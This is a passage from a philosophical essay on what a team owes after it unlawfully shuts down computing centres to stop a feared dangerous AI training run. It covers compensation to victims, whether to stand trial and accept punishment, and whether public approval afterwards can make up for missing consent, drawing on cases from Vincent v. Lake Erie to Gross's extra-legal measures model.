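Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, argued that people can owe compensation even for justified actions, using the example of a backpacker caught in a mountain blizzard. She finds a locked cabin, smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. She is in much the same position as the lost climber in *Perka*, but Feinberg asked what she owes the owner. She is plainly justified, yet almost everyone would agree that she should pay for the window, the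 food and the furniture.

Feinberg thought the backpacker must pay the owner for the same reason that people must repay their debts. If the owner's rights had lapsed during the storm, any money she sent him would be charity. Feinberg used the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right, which means acting against it, and violating a right, which means infringing it wrongly. The backpacker infringes the owner's right without violating it.

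Other philosophers would say that the owner never had a right to keep people off his property during a deadly storm, because a complete description of his right would include an exception for emergencies. Eggert objects that this makes rights useless for deciding what to do, because we would have to work out which acts are permissible before we could describe anyone's rights.

A simpler explanation of why the backpacker should pay is that she gained at the owner's expense. On this view, whoever gained should pay, rather than whoever infringed a right. The backpacker did both, but in the shutdown case the team does the harm and nearly everyone alive gains.

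A court had dealt with a similar debt long before Feinberg wrote. In November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm began. No tug would tow the ship, so the crew kept it tied up, replacing each rope as it wore through or broke. The waves threw the hull against the dock and did $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota found that the crew had acted prudently but that the shipowner still had to pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. If the ropes had broken without anyone's negligence and the ship had hit another dock, its owner would have owed nothing. The majority compared the shipowner to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can. Two judges disagreed because they regarded the damage as an unavoidable accident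 and thought that someone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts this risk.

Such debts can far exceed $500. Philip Powers, a hiker in trouble in Arizona with no phone signal, lit fires to attract help. The first, described in *USA v. Powers* (2025), burned about a tenth of an acre. A later one spread over 230 acres, and a judge held him responsible for about $300,000, according to Wilderness Magazine's *Should this tramper have been fined $300,000 for starting a forest fire?*. The magazine called the fire reckless, so he may have owed the money for carelessness as much as for saving himself. But a careful person could do more damage in an emergency than they could ever pay for.

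States have not agreed on a rule for compensating harm done out of necessity. Article 27 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) leaves the question of compensation open and refers only to "material loss". A state that bombed a computing centre and established necessity might therefore still have to pay for the building, but the article doesn't mention grief or apology. Under the article, necessity suspends an obligation only while the emergency lasts.

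### What the team in variant A owes

Thomson also described a case in which the loss is a life. A villain drives a tank at you with a child tied to the front. You have nowhere to hide, so you destroy the tank and kill them both. Feinberg thought you would owe the driver nothing, but would have a strong obligation to set things straight somehow with the child's parents. The 40 resemble the child because the team kills them in the course of stopping something else, and they have done nothing to lose their rights.

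The team could reply that it has made nobody worse off. Compensation usually aims to put people where they would have been if the act had never happened. The dock would have been undamaged without the crew's ropes. Without the shutdown, though, the 40 and their families would have died in the catastrophe and the $30 billion would have been lost, so by this measure the team owes nobody anything.

That reply compares the victims with the wrong people. Suppose a flood is about to destroy a whole valley, and the villagers save their homes by sending the water through one farm. It would be strange to tell the farmer that he has no claim because the flood would have reached him anyway. His neighbours kept their houses because he lost his. In the same way, the families of the 40 can compare themselves with everyone who survived the shutdown unharmed.

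The team owes the families an explanation first. It should tell them directly what it knew, which alternatives it rejected and why it gave no warning, so that they don't have to learn this from the news. It also owes them an apology. People who apologise normally imply that they would act differently next time, but an honest team in A would have to admit that it would do the same again. It can still say that the dead had a right not to be killed, that they had done nothing to weaken it, and that the team killed them. Some families will find an apology without repentance worthless, and the team has no right to their forgiveness.

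Money is the easier part of what the team owes them, though it can replace only lost income and care. Even $10 million for each of the 40 deaths would total $400 million, less than 2% of the economic losses.

The three rival companies have unequal claims. The Supreme Court of Minnesota distinguished the damaged dock from property that has to be destroyed because it is itself the threat. The dangerous training run was itself the threat, so the company behind it has little claim to payment for losing it. If that company had checked its system carefully, it might cite Thomson, who thought she would owe compensation for killing someone who threatened her life through no fault of his own. But the company chose a risky project for profit, and it lost only money. If the company had been careless, it would itself owe the families something, since its project made the shutdown necessary.

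Nothing in the shutdown case suggests that the other two companies were doing anything dangerous. They are more like the dock's owner, and the team owes them for repairs and lost business. The team should also have let all three companies reopen as soon as it was safe, just as a state must resume its obligations when an emergency ends. The team's own employer has no good claim to keep the profit from its six-month lead, even if it knew nothing about the plan.

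Most members of the public lost an afternoon's card payments or a delivery and kept their lives, so it is hard to see why the team should pay them. A shopkeeper whose business collapsed has a much better claim to compensation. But the team decided for all of them, so they are all entitled to see its evidence, including any that counts against the decision. They need it to tell whether they are in A or in C, where the danger was unreal, and to decide what to do with the six months.

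### Whether the survivors should share the bill

No team of employees could pay $30 billion, so most of the victims would get nothing if only the people who infringed their rights had to pay. The same sum divided among the roughly eight billion people the shutdown saved comes to $3.75 each.

The people who were saved can fairly refuse to reward the team or cover its costs, because they never asked to be saved. Someone who paints your house while you are on holiday cannot send you a bill, however good the work. But they cannot give the bereaved the same answer, because the bereaved did not choose to provide the benefit and lost far more for it than anyone else. The Minnesota judges noted that when public necessity requires the government to take private property, the government must pay for it. That rule doesn't cover the shutdown, because the team was not the government, but the usual reason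 for it still applies, which is that a few people should not bear the losses from something that benefits everyone.

The survivors would owe money without sharing the team's guilt. Walzer thought that citizens who punish a guilty politician dirty their own hands, and must then find a way to bear a penalty themselves. But the shutdown team, unlike his politician, did not act in the citizens' name or anyone else's. A taxpayer can help to support the families of the 40 while believing that the team had no right to decide for her.

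If the public always paid all the compensation, the next team would have less reason to look for a milder method. The team that acted should therefore pay what it can, and its employer should hand over what it gained, before taxpayers cover the rest. The families should not have to wait while these parties argue, so a public fund could pay them at once and recover the money later.

In variant C the shutdown saved nobody, so there are no beneficiaries to share the cost, and the argument from gain applies only to the team's employer. A government might still help the victims, as it would after an earthquake. It would probably have to decide before anyone had established which variant had occurred, and the families would need the money just as much in either case.

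## Whether someone who acted rightly should stand trial and accept punishment

The police will still want to question a team that has apologised to the families and paid them what it can. When people say that someone who broke the law for a good reason should face the consequences, they may mean any of three things. Surrendering to a court means staying within reach of the police, admitting what one did and turning up for trial. Accepting a conviction means agreeing that the verdict is right. Accepting a sentence means serving it. A person can do one without the others. Wynd Kaufmyn, for instance, was willing to go to jail but never agreed that she belonged there.

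### Answering and being liable

The philosopher Antony Duff's *Answering for Crime* (2007) bases its account of criminal law on the difference between being answerable for an act and being liable to conviction for it. His *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives an everyday example. You come home to find your parked car badly damaged, and I tell you that I drove into it. You shouldn't blame me yet, but you can expect an explanation, and you can criticise me if I shrug and walk off. If I explain that I swerved to avoid a small boy, you have no reason to blame me, though you may well blame me if it was a snail. Claiming to have acted rightly is a way of answering for the act, so it can't be a reason for refusing to answer.

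Duff thinks a criminal trial has the same structure. Until the prosecution proves that the defendant committed the offence, the defendant has nothing to answer for in court. After that, the court may presume guilt unless the defendant produces evidence of a defence, such as self-defence, which the prosecution must then disprove. Luis Duarte D'Almeida argues in *O Call Me Not to Justify the Wrong* that this misdescribes how the law separates offences from defences, and he also objects to it on normative grounds. But the team's duty to explain 40 deaths doesn't depend on how the law separates the two.

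People owe each other explanations more readily outside court than in it. If I knock over your vase by pure accident, you will rightly expect me to tell you how it happened, although no prosecutor could convict me. The shutdown team therefore owes an explanation as well as its attendance at trial. A defendant usually has a legal right to stay silent while the prosecution tries to prove its case, but a team that relied on this right would not have given the explanation it owes.

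### Arguments for submitting

Martin Luther King gave the best-known argument for accepting punishment in 1963, in a letter from the jail in Birmingham, Alabama, where he was being held for marching in defiance of a court order. He wrote that a person who breaks an unjust law should do so openly, lovingly and with a willingness to accept the penalty. He thought that someone who goes to prison to stir the community's conscience shows the highest respect for law. The political philosopher John Rawls held a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, he defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies, and held that those who commit it accept the legal consequences to show their fidelity to law.

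According to the argument from fidelity, the legal system as a whole deserves support, and someone who breaks one of its rules and hides from its courts treats the whole system as optional, while someone who appears in court disputes only the rule they broke. A lawbreaker who supports the system should therefore appear in court.

Critics mostly attack the first premise, since people who suffer serious injustice may have little reason to respect the system that inflicts it. The shutdown team can't easily make this reply, because it doesn't object to the laws against killing and destroying property, and its own members rely on them. But the team could accept the argument and still appeal a verdict it disagrees with, because appeals are part of the legal system too.

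A second argument is about fairness. Other people feared the training run just as much and still obeyed the law, leaving the decision to shared institutions that they thought were getting it wrong. The team benefited from their restraint, because its company could not have operated if every frightened person had disabled a computing centre. The team took a freedom that the others gave up, so it should not also escape the legal risk that deterred them. Kent Greenawalt noted that trespassers break the same law whether or not they have a cause, which is a related reason to treat principled lawbreakers like everyone else. But equal treatment includes equal access to defences. A worried researcher who had acted instead of holding back could have pleaded necessity, so fairness gives the team no reason to forgo that plea.

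The strongest argument for a trial is that the team overrode people who were entitled to a say in whether to run this risk. It is too late to give them a vote on the shutdown, but a trial can still make the team answer questions it did not choose, in front of someone who can reject its answers. A letter of apology can't do this, however honest, because the team decides what goes in it.

The last argument is that accepting punishment shows sincerity. Ní Chearnaigh (2026), in *Climate protest and conscientious motivation after R v Hallam*, quotes the English judge Lord Hoffmann, who said in 2006 that protesters vouch for their beliefs by accepting the law's penalties. The reasoning is that insincere people avoid hardships like prison, so a person who accepts prison probably means what he says.

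Willingness to accept punishment is useful evidence about someone who sits down in a road, but much less useful about the shutdown. The team in variant C was sincere, but there was no danger. The team in variant D might think that power was worth a few years in prison. Camus's assassins were ready to die for what they had done, but their readiness didn't show whether they had killed the right man.

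### Arguments against accepting punishment

The American historian Howard Zinn thought that protesters who had done right should keep protesting after a judge sentenced them. He was arguing against the Supreme Court justice Abe Fortas, who wrote in 1968 that people who break a law on principle must accept their punishment once the courts have upheld it. Zinn thought that punishing a justified act was another injustice, and that people could protest the arrests and sentences as they had protested the original wrong.

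He argues that criminal punishment condemns what the person did, so if the act was right, the condemnation is false. He concludes that someone who cares about the cause should not accept the punishment without complaint, because doing so helps make the falsehood respectable.

The first two steps are sound, but the third supports a weaker conclusion than Zinn's admirers sometimes draw from it. A footballer whom the referee wrongly sends off should leave the pitch, and can tell everyone afterwards that the referee was wrong. He accepts the sanction without accepting the judgment behind it. The comparison is weaker when the sanction is 20 years in prison. The political theorist William Scheuerman argues that it is unreasonable to expect people to accept very long sentences or heavy fines willingly.

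The philosopher Candice Delmas distinguishes four demands that people make of civil disobedients: to submit to arrest and prosecution, to plead guilty, to offer no defence, and not to complain about the punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that only the first follows from the idea that civil disobedients should not evade the law. Another philosopher, Piero Moraro, recommends that they plead not guilty, because pleading guilty concedes that the act was a public wrong.

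Delmas also defends some resistance that evades the law. According to Bertram (2018), in *A superb new book on the duty of resistance*, the standard view she opposes assumes a nearly just society with some serious violations of basic liberties. Where that assumption is false, she thinks covert or evasive acts, such as secretly helping undocumented migrants, can be justified. Punishment can also stop people from helping others in future, as Greenawalt pointed out.

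Greenawalt's point would strongly appeal to an emergency actor. Because the shutdown gained only six months, the team could say that it must stay free in case somebody starts another dangerous training run. But this would turn one emergency decision into a permanent job. The team has shown good judgment only once, and it can pass on its evidence from prison. It would also be claiming authority over other people, which someone helping a migrant does not do.

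### Brownlee and Lefkowitz

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee proposes two legal defences for people who break the law on principle. One is an excuse based on the demands of conviction, for people who had deep and sincere reasons to believe that they were justified. The other is a justification of necessity, for a reasonable and restrained response to threats to basic needs.

Brownlee (2023) draws the excuse from the legal scholar Jeremy Horder, who applied it to some conscientious objectors. In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, she argues that it fits some civil disobedients better, including non-violent climate activists, because they are willing to be seen and to bear the risks of acting on their convictions. Under her proposals, the police would still arrest such people and prosecutors would still charge them. She is therefore defending their right to answer for their actions and have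 a court take that answer seriously, which presupposes that they come to court.

Her justification might seem to cover variant A, since staying alive is a basic need, but the team would still have to show that its response was restrained when 40 people had died. Extending her excuse to killing would be dangerous, because the most fanatical defendants often have the deepest convictions and would then have the best excuse.

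David Lefkowitz takes a middle position in *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience* (2007). He argues that because democratic debates have to end so that someone can decide, a minority can often say that it would have won with more time or money. It should therefore be able to keep contesting the result, and he thinks this includes a moral right to suitably restrained civil disobedience.

Lefkowitz then uses Feinberg's distinction between a penalty, such as a parking fine, and a punishment, such as a prison sentence for assault. Both impose a burden, but a punishment also expresses condemnation. Lefkowitz concludes that the state may penalise people who exercise their moral right to disobey, partly to give them a reason to think carefully first, but may not condemn them.

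The shutdown team can't claim this right, because Lefkowitz thinks civil disobedients may only try to persuade. His distinction between punishment and penalties is still helpful in variant A. Condemning the team would falsely imply that it acted wrongly, yet many people would find it intolerable if a private group could make such a decision without facing consequences. A penalty would impose consequences on the team without condemning it.

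It is hard to find a penalty that suits 40 deaths. A fine as small as a parking ticket would insult the families, and nobody will believe that ten years in prison expresses no disapproval. A court might do better to bar the team from running AI projects and confiscate whatever it gained. This would punish a team that acted for power much more than an honest team, which would lose little that it wanted.

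### Ellsberg and Snowden

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He hid for about two weeks while he passed on more copies, then surrendered to federal authorities in Boston and said he was ready to answer for what he had done. He faced up to 115 years in prison. In 1973 the judge dismissed the charges because of government misconduct, which included a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

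Ellsberg surrendered, pleaded not guilty and fought the case until the judge dismissed it. He was never punished, although people often cite him as someone who accepted his punishment.

Edward Snowden left the United States in 2013, before newspapers published documents he had taken from the National Security Agency. The documents showed how widely the agency was collecting people's communications. He named himself as the source within days of publication. The United States revoked his passport while he was on his way out of Hong Kong, and he has lived in Russia ever since. Scheuerman and Brownlee both count his leaks as civil disobedience because he took responsibility afterwards and tried to justify himself in public.

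Snowden has explained himself in interviews and a memoir, but not to a questioner who could compel an answer or a tribunal that could reject it, so by Duff's standard he has only partly answered for what he did. He has replied that an American court would not give him a real chance to answer, because the Espionage Act, under which he and Ellsberg were both charged, has no defence for disclosures in the public interest. Ellsberg's experience supports him. When Ellsberg's lawyer asked him in court why he had copied the papers, the judge would not let him explain. Ellsberg later said that Snowden had been right to leave, partly because he did not expect the government to let Snowden be free on bail and speak before his trial, as Ellsberg had been.

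The duty to stand trial therefore depends on what the court will hear. If a judge barred the shutdown team from mentioning the danger from AI, the trial would establish who disabled the computing centres, which the team had already admitted, and the families might learn little else.

But Snowden is a poor model for the shutdown team. He gave information to the public, who could then decide what to do about surveillance, whereas the team made the decision itself, and people died. Their families have a much stronger claim to question the people responsible than a government has to question the source of an embarrassing leak.

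### A shutdown is not a sit-in

Most of these arguments were written for acts that are open, limited and meant to persuade, whereas the shutdown is secret and coercive, and its deaths are irreversible. A team that stops three companies is hardly sending a message, and Rawls thought that interfering with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the message of civil disobedience.

Some of the contrast is exaggerated. Rawls wanted civil disobedients to warn the authorities beforehand, but Ronald Dworkin and others objected that a warning often lets the police prevent the protest. Several theorists now ask only that people take responsibility afterwards, which the shutdown team could do. Real protests have also used pressure. After the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, King came to think that appeals to conscience were not enough without what he called "constructive coercive power".

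The shutdown still differs from a protest in who decides whether the project continues. A protester who blocks a road for an afternoon leaves the majority free to ignore her and carry on, whereas the training run's supporters cannot continue until the centres reopen, and by then their project may have ended permanently. Delmas would call the shutdown uncivil disobedience, a term for covert, violent, evasive or offensive acts, whether or not they are justified.

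A defender of the team could argue that it has a weaker duty than protesters do to submit to trial and punishment. King and Rawls want protesters to accept punishment because it strengthens their appeal to the public. The team was trying to stop the run, not to persuade the public, and a later trial could not change whether it succeeded. In the same way, a soldier who blows up a bridge does not need to give himself up to make his argument stronger.

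This is right about persuasion as a reason for accepting punishment, but the other reasons are stronger in the team's case. The team acted in secret, so nobody could check its evidence beforehand, and the first real check must come afterwards. It also coerced people, and it owes them an account that a protester does not owe to passers-by who were free to ignore her. An honest account is also one of the few things a court can still obtain for the families of the dead. The team therefore has a much stronger duty to surrender than Kaufmyn had, and less reason to treat punishment as a sign of its conscience.

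The duty to stand trial may allow a short delay. Ellsberg finished distributing the Pentagon Papers before he gave himself up. If an immediate arrest would let the dangerous run restart, the team could fairly wait until that risk had passed. It couldn't use this reason to stay hidden afterward, and while it waits it should leave a full account where investigators will find it.

### How English courts sentence people who act on conscience

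In the 2006 ruling, Lord Hoffmann described an understanding in which protesters keep a sense of proportion and accept their penalties. In return, the police and prosecutors show restraint, and magistrates take conscientious motives into account. The magistrates in the cases before him had given conditional discharges, which meant no punishment unless the person offended again.

Sentences have since become much heavier. In October 2022 two supporters of the climate group Just Stop Oil, Morgan Trowland and Marcus Decker, climbed a bridge on the M25, London's orbital motorway, and stayed there for about 36 hours, delaying more than half a million vehicles. A judge sentenced Trowland to three years in prison and Decker to two years and seven months, under a new offence of public nuisance that carries a maximum of ten years. In 2023 the Court of Appeal called the sentences severe but upheld them.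 It said that judges must not assess the merits of a protester's cause, and that a conscientious motive could reduce a protester's culpability, but less so the more extreme the protest.

Sixteen more Just Stop Oil protesters appealed to the Court of Appeal in *Julian Roger Hallam & Ors v R* (2025). Roger Hallam and four others had organised a protest in which people climbed onto gantries over the M25 on four successive days, affecting more than 700,000 vehicles. The trial judge had given their motives no weight. The appeal judges ruled this a mistake, because a sincere motive should count for something in all but the most exceptional and extreme cases. They cut Hallam's sentence from five years to four, and the other organisers' sentences from four years to three or two and a half. They would not reduce the sentences further, partly because Hallam had told a planning meeting that he wanted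 enough disruption to force the government to act, and the court regarded compelling people as very different from persuading them.

English courts reduce sentences only a little for acts of conscience, and the reductions in that case are the best measure of how much. Other considerations, such as one organiser's youth, also account for part of those reductions. In October 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

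A case from 2026 is closer to the shutdown because the defendants wanted to stop a company's work directly. In August 2024, four members of Palestine Action broke into the arms company Elbit Systems' factory near Bristol and smashed equipment. Insurers paid £1.175 million. One of the four, Samuel Corner, hit a police sergeant with a sledgehammer and fractured her spine. Mr Justice Johnson (2026), in *R v Charlotte Head and others sentencing remarks*, gave Corner a total of eight years and eight months. The other three received about five and a half to six years, including a year on licence.

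Johnson found that the damage had a "terrorist connection" because the four had meant to influence the British government and intimidate people who worked for Elbit or its partners, in support of a political cause. This lengthened their sentences, but he reduced the increase significantly because they had partly wanted to save civilians in Gaza and had not intended to injure anyone. In *UK terrorist sentence for Palestine Action activist marks dangerous move*, Amnesty International UK calls it completely disproportionate to punish protesters for criminal damage as if they were terrorists. Ní Chearnaigh points out that a political motive can now shorten a sentence under the *Hallam* ruling or help lengthen it under terrorism law, and that no appeal court has yet reconciled the two.

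Johnson also refused to treat the raid as civil disobedience, because the four had shown no restraint, still maintained that their conduct was lawful, and refused to accept the consequences. The lack of restraint was surely reason enough. Holding their legal argument against them is harder to defend, because a defendant who claims a justification is answering the charge. If courts treat that claim as a refusal to accept the consequences, people who honestly believe they were right must either pretend otherwise or lose a chance of leniency. The M25 organisers had also been convicted after contesting their case, but the Court of Appeal still gave their motives some weight.

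A jury's verdict on such an act is also less settled than talk of "accepting" it suggests, because another jury might decide differently. Eight other people stood trial over the same factory raid in the summer of 2026. *Jury Refuses to Convict Palestine Action Activists* (Novara Media, 2026) reported that the jury deliberated for more than 37 hours and convicted one of them of criminal damage, but could not reach verdicts on the other seven. The evidence against the two groups may have differed, but it would still be odd to expect the four people convicted by the first jury to believe in their own guilt because of which jury they got. In September, *Four Palestine Action activists to appeal against terrorism sentences* (Shehadi, 2026) reported that those four would challenge their sentences, which is compatible with respect for the courts.

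Two features of these cases would trouble the shutdown team and the families. Johnson said that Elbit was not on trial and declined to make findings about its conduct. A judge who took the same approach to an AI company would sentence the teams in A and C based on what they believed, without deciding whether the danger was real. That question could come up before sentencing if the team were allowed to plead necessity to the jury. But Ní Chearnaigh shows that English courts have been closing the defences through which climate protesters once explained their reasons to juries, so motives increasingly matter only after conviction.

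Johnson also ordered no compensation, because people serving long sentences were unlikely to be able to pay it. Elbit and the injured sergeant would have to sue for it. Long prison terms for the shutdown team would likewise leave the families without court-ordered compensation, and they might prefer that the team's members kept earning.

### What the team owes in each variant

| Variant | Surrender and explain? | Agree with a conviction? | Serve the sentence? |
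|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes, if the court heard its reasons |
| B | Yes | Yes, unless its fear fully excuses it | Yes |
| C | Yes | No, if it took proper care | Yes, if the court heard its reasons |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it should give up what it gained |

The team in A should give itself up, plead not guilty and appeal if it loses. If a jury acquits it, it owes the court nothing more. If the courts convict it after hearing its whole case, it should serve the sentence while continuing to say that the verdict is wrong. Running away would mean putting its own judgment above everyone else's a second time, this time with no catastrophe to prevent.

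A rule that lets a team refuse an unjust sentence if it was really right would be simpler, but the team in C would use it too, because it is equally sure that it was right. In C, the duty to explain is at least as strong as in A, because other people need to know how researchers who took care came to believe in a danger that did not exist. The team can deny that it deserves blame if it took care, but it can't keep telling the families that the deaths were necessary once the evidence shows otherwise.

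If the court never let the team in A or C give its reasons, the team has a weaker duty to serve a long sentence. It is less clear whether the team may leave the country. Before leaving, it should at least tell the families everything it would have told the jury and take their questions.

In B, a verdict that the shutdown was unnecessary would be correct. Unless a court excuses the team because it acted out of terror, the team has no good reason to dispute a conviction for carelessness. An early guilty plea would spare the families a long trial but could leave them without an explanation, so the team should give a full account whether or not it pleads guilty.

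The team in D would have the greatest duty to answer for its actions, but would probably be the least willing to do so. Robinson and Hurd might say that the shutdown itself was justified, and a court that agreed might have to acquit. If the team wanted power, it should still admit this, and it should accept a conviction if the law makes its motive relevant. A judge should be slow to give the team credit for accepting prison without protest, because a team that keeps its six-month lead may think the lead is worth the sentence.

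## Whether approval afterward can make up for missing consent

Suppose the team in variant A has confessed and stood trial, and everyone now accepts that the danger was real. Legislatures vote to thank the team, and polls show that most people are glad it acted. Such a vote is a ratification, meaning that the public or its institutions approve an unlawful act afterward.

A ratification might show that the act was legitimate, meaning that the team had a right to impose the shutdown on other people. Or it might only lessen the offence, by sparing the team a penalty and leaving fewer people with a complaint. The difference matters to the mother whose son died in the shutdown. If the act was legitimate, she has to accept the decision as she would a law she had voted against, but if the vote only lessened the offence, she can still say that the team had no right to make the decision.

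### Officials who break the law for the public

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* contains an early defence of lawbreaking by rulers. Locke thought that strict obedience to the law sometimes does harm, as when it stops people from pulling down an innocent man's house to keep a fire next door from spreading. He therefore argued that rulers should have the power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law.

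The legal scholar Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, points out that Locke's rulers never have to ask for approval. Locke assumed that the people had tacitly accepted prerogative in general, in advance. If they think a ruler has abused it, their only remedy is revolution. Locke repeated a saying that good princes are the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because worse princes later rely on the precedents good ones set.

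Thomas Jefferson thought officials should seek approval for each such act. In 1803, as president, he bought Louisiana from France, although he believed the constitution gave the federal government no power to do so. He compared the purchase to a good but unauthorised bargain that a guardian makes for a child. When the child grows up, the guardian must explain himself and say, "you may disavow me". Gross notes that Jefferson made this admission in a private letter, which is a poor way to ask the public to judge what he did.

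Jefferson returned to the subject in an 1810 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, arguing that high officials must sometimes break the law on great occasions, at their own peril, and then trust their country to judge them justly. His main example was General James Wilkinson, who had seized suspected conspirators in New Orleans and sent them to the capital, although they had a legal right to be tried in New Orleans. Wilkinson expected an attack by the followers of Aaron Burr, a former vice president, and by a British fleet. There was no fleet, and Burr's band never reached the Mississippi. Jefferson said that people must judge Wilkinson by what he knew at the time. That standard would also help the careful but mistaken team in variant C.

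The letter is less reassuring about accountability. Jefferson argued that Wilkinson could not leave the prisoners to the local courts, partly because the judges were apathetic and nobody knew the juries' views. His praise for the public's judgment is less convincing when he also defends bypassing juries because they were unpredictable.

Jefferson also imagined that Spain had offered to sell Florida three weeks before Congress met. He thought the president should normally wait for Congress, but should buy at once if he foresaw that an obstructive congressman would delay the vote until the chance had gone. The editor's introduction to *Letter to John B. Colvin* notes that this no longer seems to be about self-preservation. Within a single letter, Jefferson had extended his argument beyond emergencies to cover a lost bargain.

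In *Message to Congress in Special Session* (1861), Abraham Lincoln publicly asked Congress to approve measures he had already taken. The American Civil War had begun in April, while Congress was not sitting, and he had called out the militia, blockaded Southern ports, moved public money to defence and, in some places, suspended the right to have a court review a detention. In July he told Congress that he had taken such measures "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them. Congress approved his military measures the next month.

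Lincoln added that he believed he had done nothing that Congress could not have authorised. This is a sensible limit on ratification, because it is hard to see how a body with no power to permit an act beforehand could gain the power to approve it afterward.

The English constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey accepted that officials might have to act illegally in an emergency. He thought that if they did so in good faith, Parliament should afterwards pass an Act of Indemnity to protect them from legal liability. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law* (2006), stresses that Dicey did not recommend this as the normal way to handle a crisis, and preferred a statute under which judges could check that officials had acted in a "spirit of legality".

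All four wrote about people who already held public power. Jefferson said that only those who accept great responsibilities may take such risks. A minister who ordered the shutdown could appeal to this tradition, but the team held no office, and nobody had entrusted it with the public's safety.

### Captain Little and the *Flying Fish*

During hostilities with France in the late 1790s, Congress authorised the American navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's orders also covered ships coming from French ports. On 2 December 1799, Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish*, which was carrying coffee from Jérémie, in what is now Haiti, to the island of St Thomas. The ship turned out to be Danish.

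The trial judge returned the ship and its cargo but refused to award damages, because Little had good reason to suspect that the ship was American. A higher court awarded the owners $8,504, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the award in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that he had at first wanted to excuse Little from paying, since the captain had followed orders, but had concluded that the president's instructions could not make an unlawful seizure lawful. In 1807 Congress repaid Little the damages, interest and costs.

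Pfander and Hunt (2010), in *Public Wrongs and Private Bills*, show that this was part of a regular system. A court decided whether an officer had broken the law, and the officer could then petition Congress for a private bill to cover what he owed. They contrast this system with modern American law, in which judges weigh the victim's interests against the official's and often avoid saying whether the official acted legally.

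The court's decision concerned the claim of the *Flying Fish*'s owners, and Congress's concerned the officer. The owners had no vote in Congress, but their right to be paid did not depend on it, because the court had judged the seizure illegal. Congress was entitled to spend American money on an American officer, and it did so without claiming to forgive him on the owners' behalf. According to Gross, it did not mean to make the seizure lawful either.

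A legislature could treat the shutdown team similarly. After a court ruled the shutdown illegal and ordered damages, the legislature could pay the damages from public funds and pardon the team. This would help both the team and the victims who received money, but it would not imply that the team had been entitled to decide for the victims.

### Gross's extra-legal measures model

Gross developed the tradition into a general model after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He thought constitutional democracies usually respond to emergencies in one of two unsatisfactory ways. Some insist that the ordinary law is enough, and then ignore what officials do when it isn't. Others stretch the law to cover the emergency, and the new powers remain after it ends.

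Gross proposes that officials should occasionally break the law and say so. Like Walzer, he uses the example of a prisoner who knows where a bomb is hidden. He would keep an absolute legal ban on torture, even though he expects that the police would torture this prisoner. The ban would give the public a standard for judging the police.

The process begins when an official breaks the law because she believes it is necessary to avert a grave public danger. She then has to disclose what she did, admit it was unlawful and give her reasons. The public debates the matter, directly or through its representatives, and either ratifies the act or refuses to. If it refuses, she may lose her job, pay damages or go to prison. If the public never decides, she could still face the same penalties.

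Ratification can take several forms. A legislature can pass an indemnity act, prosecutors can decline to charge the official, a jury can acquit her against the evidence, or a president can pardon her. Voters can also re-elect a leader after a campaign in which the act was a major issue. Gross thinks that some of these make the act lawful, while others only release the official from liability. In his view, necessity alone never makes the act lawful, so an official who did the most useful thing available may still have committed a legal and moral wrong.

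Gross expects officials to be cautious because they have to act before they know whether the public will approve. The public may disagree with an official about how serious the danger was, decide that she violated a principle too important to give up, or simply judge wrongly. An official who knows this will break the law only if the stakes are high enough to risk her own ruin, and the worse the violation, the less confident she can be of approval. Having to defend her choice in public should also steer her towards measures she could justify.

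Andrew Jackson's experience shows how uncertain later approval can be. As a general in New Orleans in 1815, he ignored a court order to produce a prisoner and then imprisoned the judge. The court fined him $1,000 for contempt, which he paid himself. President Madison refused to ratify what he had done, and Congress repaid him only after 29 years, when he had already served two terms as president. The delay supports Gross's claim about risk. The case also suggests that a hero may eventually win approval for reasons that have little to do with the act.

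### What happens when approval becomes routine

Dyzenhaus doubts that the uncertainty would last. He argues that if governments adopted Gross's model, officials would come to expect an indemnity act after every emergency, and they would usually be right. They would then have something close to permission in advance.

He also objects to telling officials that the proper response to an emergency may lie outside the law, because the law then no longer constrains them when they are most dangerous. In *The compulsion of legality* (2009), he argues that anyone who abandons the commitment to govern emergencies through law must either make the rulers' power look lawful or accept that law does not ultimately constrain it.

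Gross denies that he is defending lawlessness, because he requires an official to admit that she broke the law and accept the possible consequences (*Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility*, 2008). He thinks this admission reaffirms the rule, whereas a court that reinterprets the rule to permit her conduct changes it for everyone. He cites Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu*, the 1944 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson wrote that a military order rarely outlasts the emergency, but that a court's approval of it leaves a principle lying about "like a loaded weapon" for later governments.

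This is a good argument against bending the law, but it doesn't resolve the worry about routine approval, which Gross's own evidence strengthens. Since 1971, Americans have been able to sue some federal officials personally for violating constitutional rights. When the officials lose, the government almost always pays. Gross compares these payments to ratification and concedes that they have become practically automatic, but says the basic logic of personal liability survives. Yet personal liability seems unlikely to restrain an official who expects someone else to pay.

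### Approval from frightened people

A frightened public may approve almost anything, especially if the harm falls on a minority. The constitutional scholar Henry Monaghan, whom Gross cites, warned that a popular president who sacrifices the interests of a small group will almost always keep political support. The wartime treatment of Japanese Americans is an example.

Gross replies that legislators can review the act after the crisis, when they are under less pressure. He does not exclude any act from ratification, because his model leaves the final judgment to the public. He says that no constitution will save people who no longer care about liberty.

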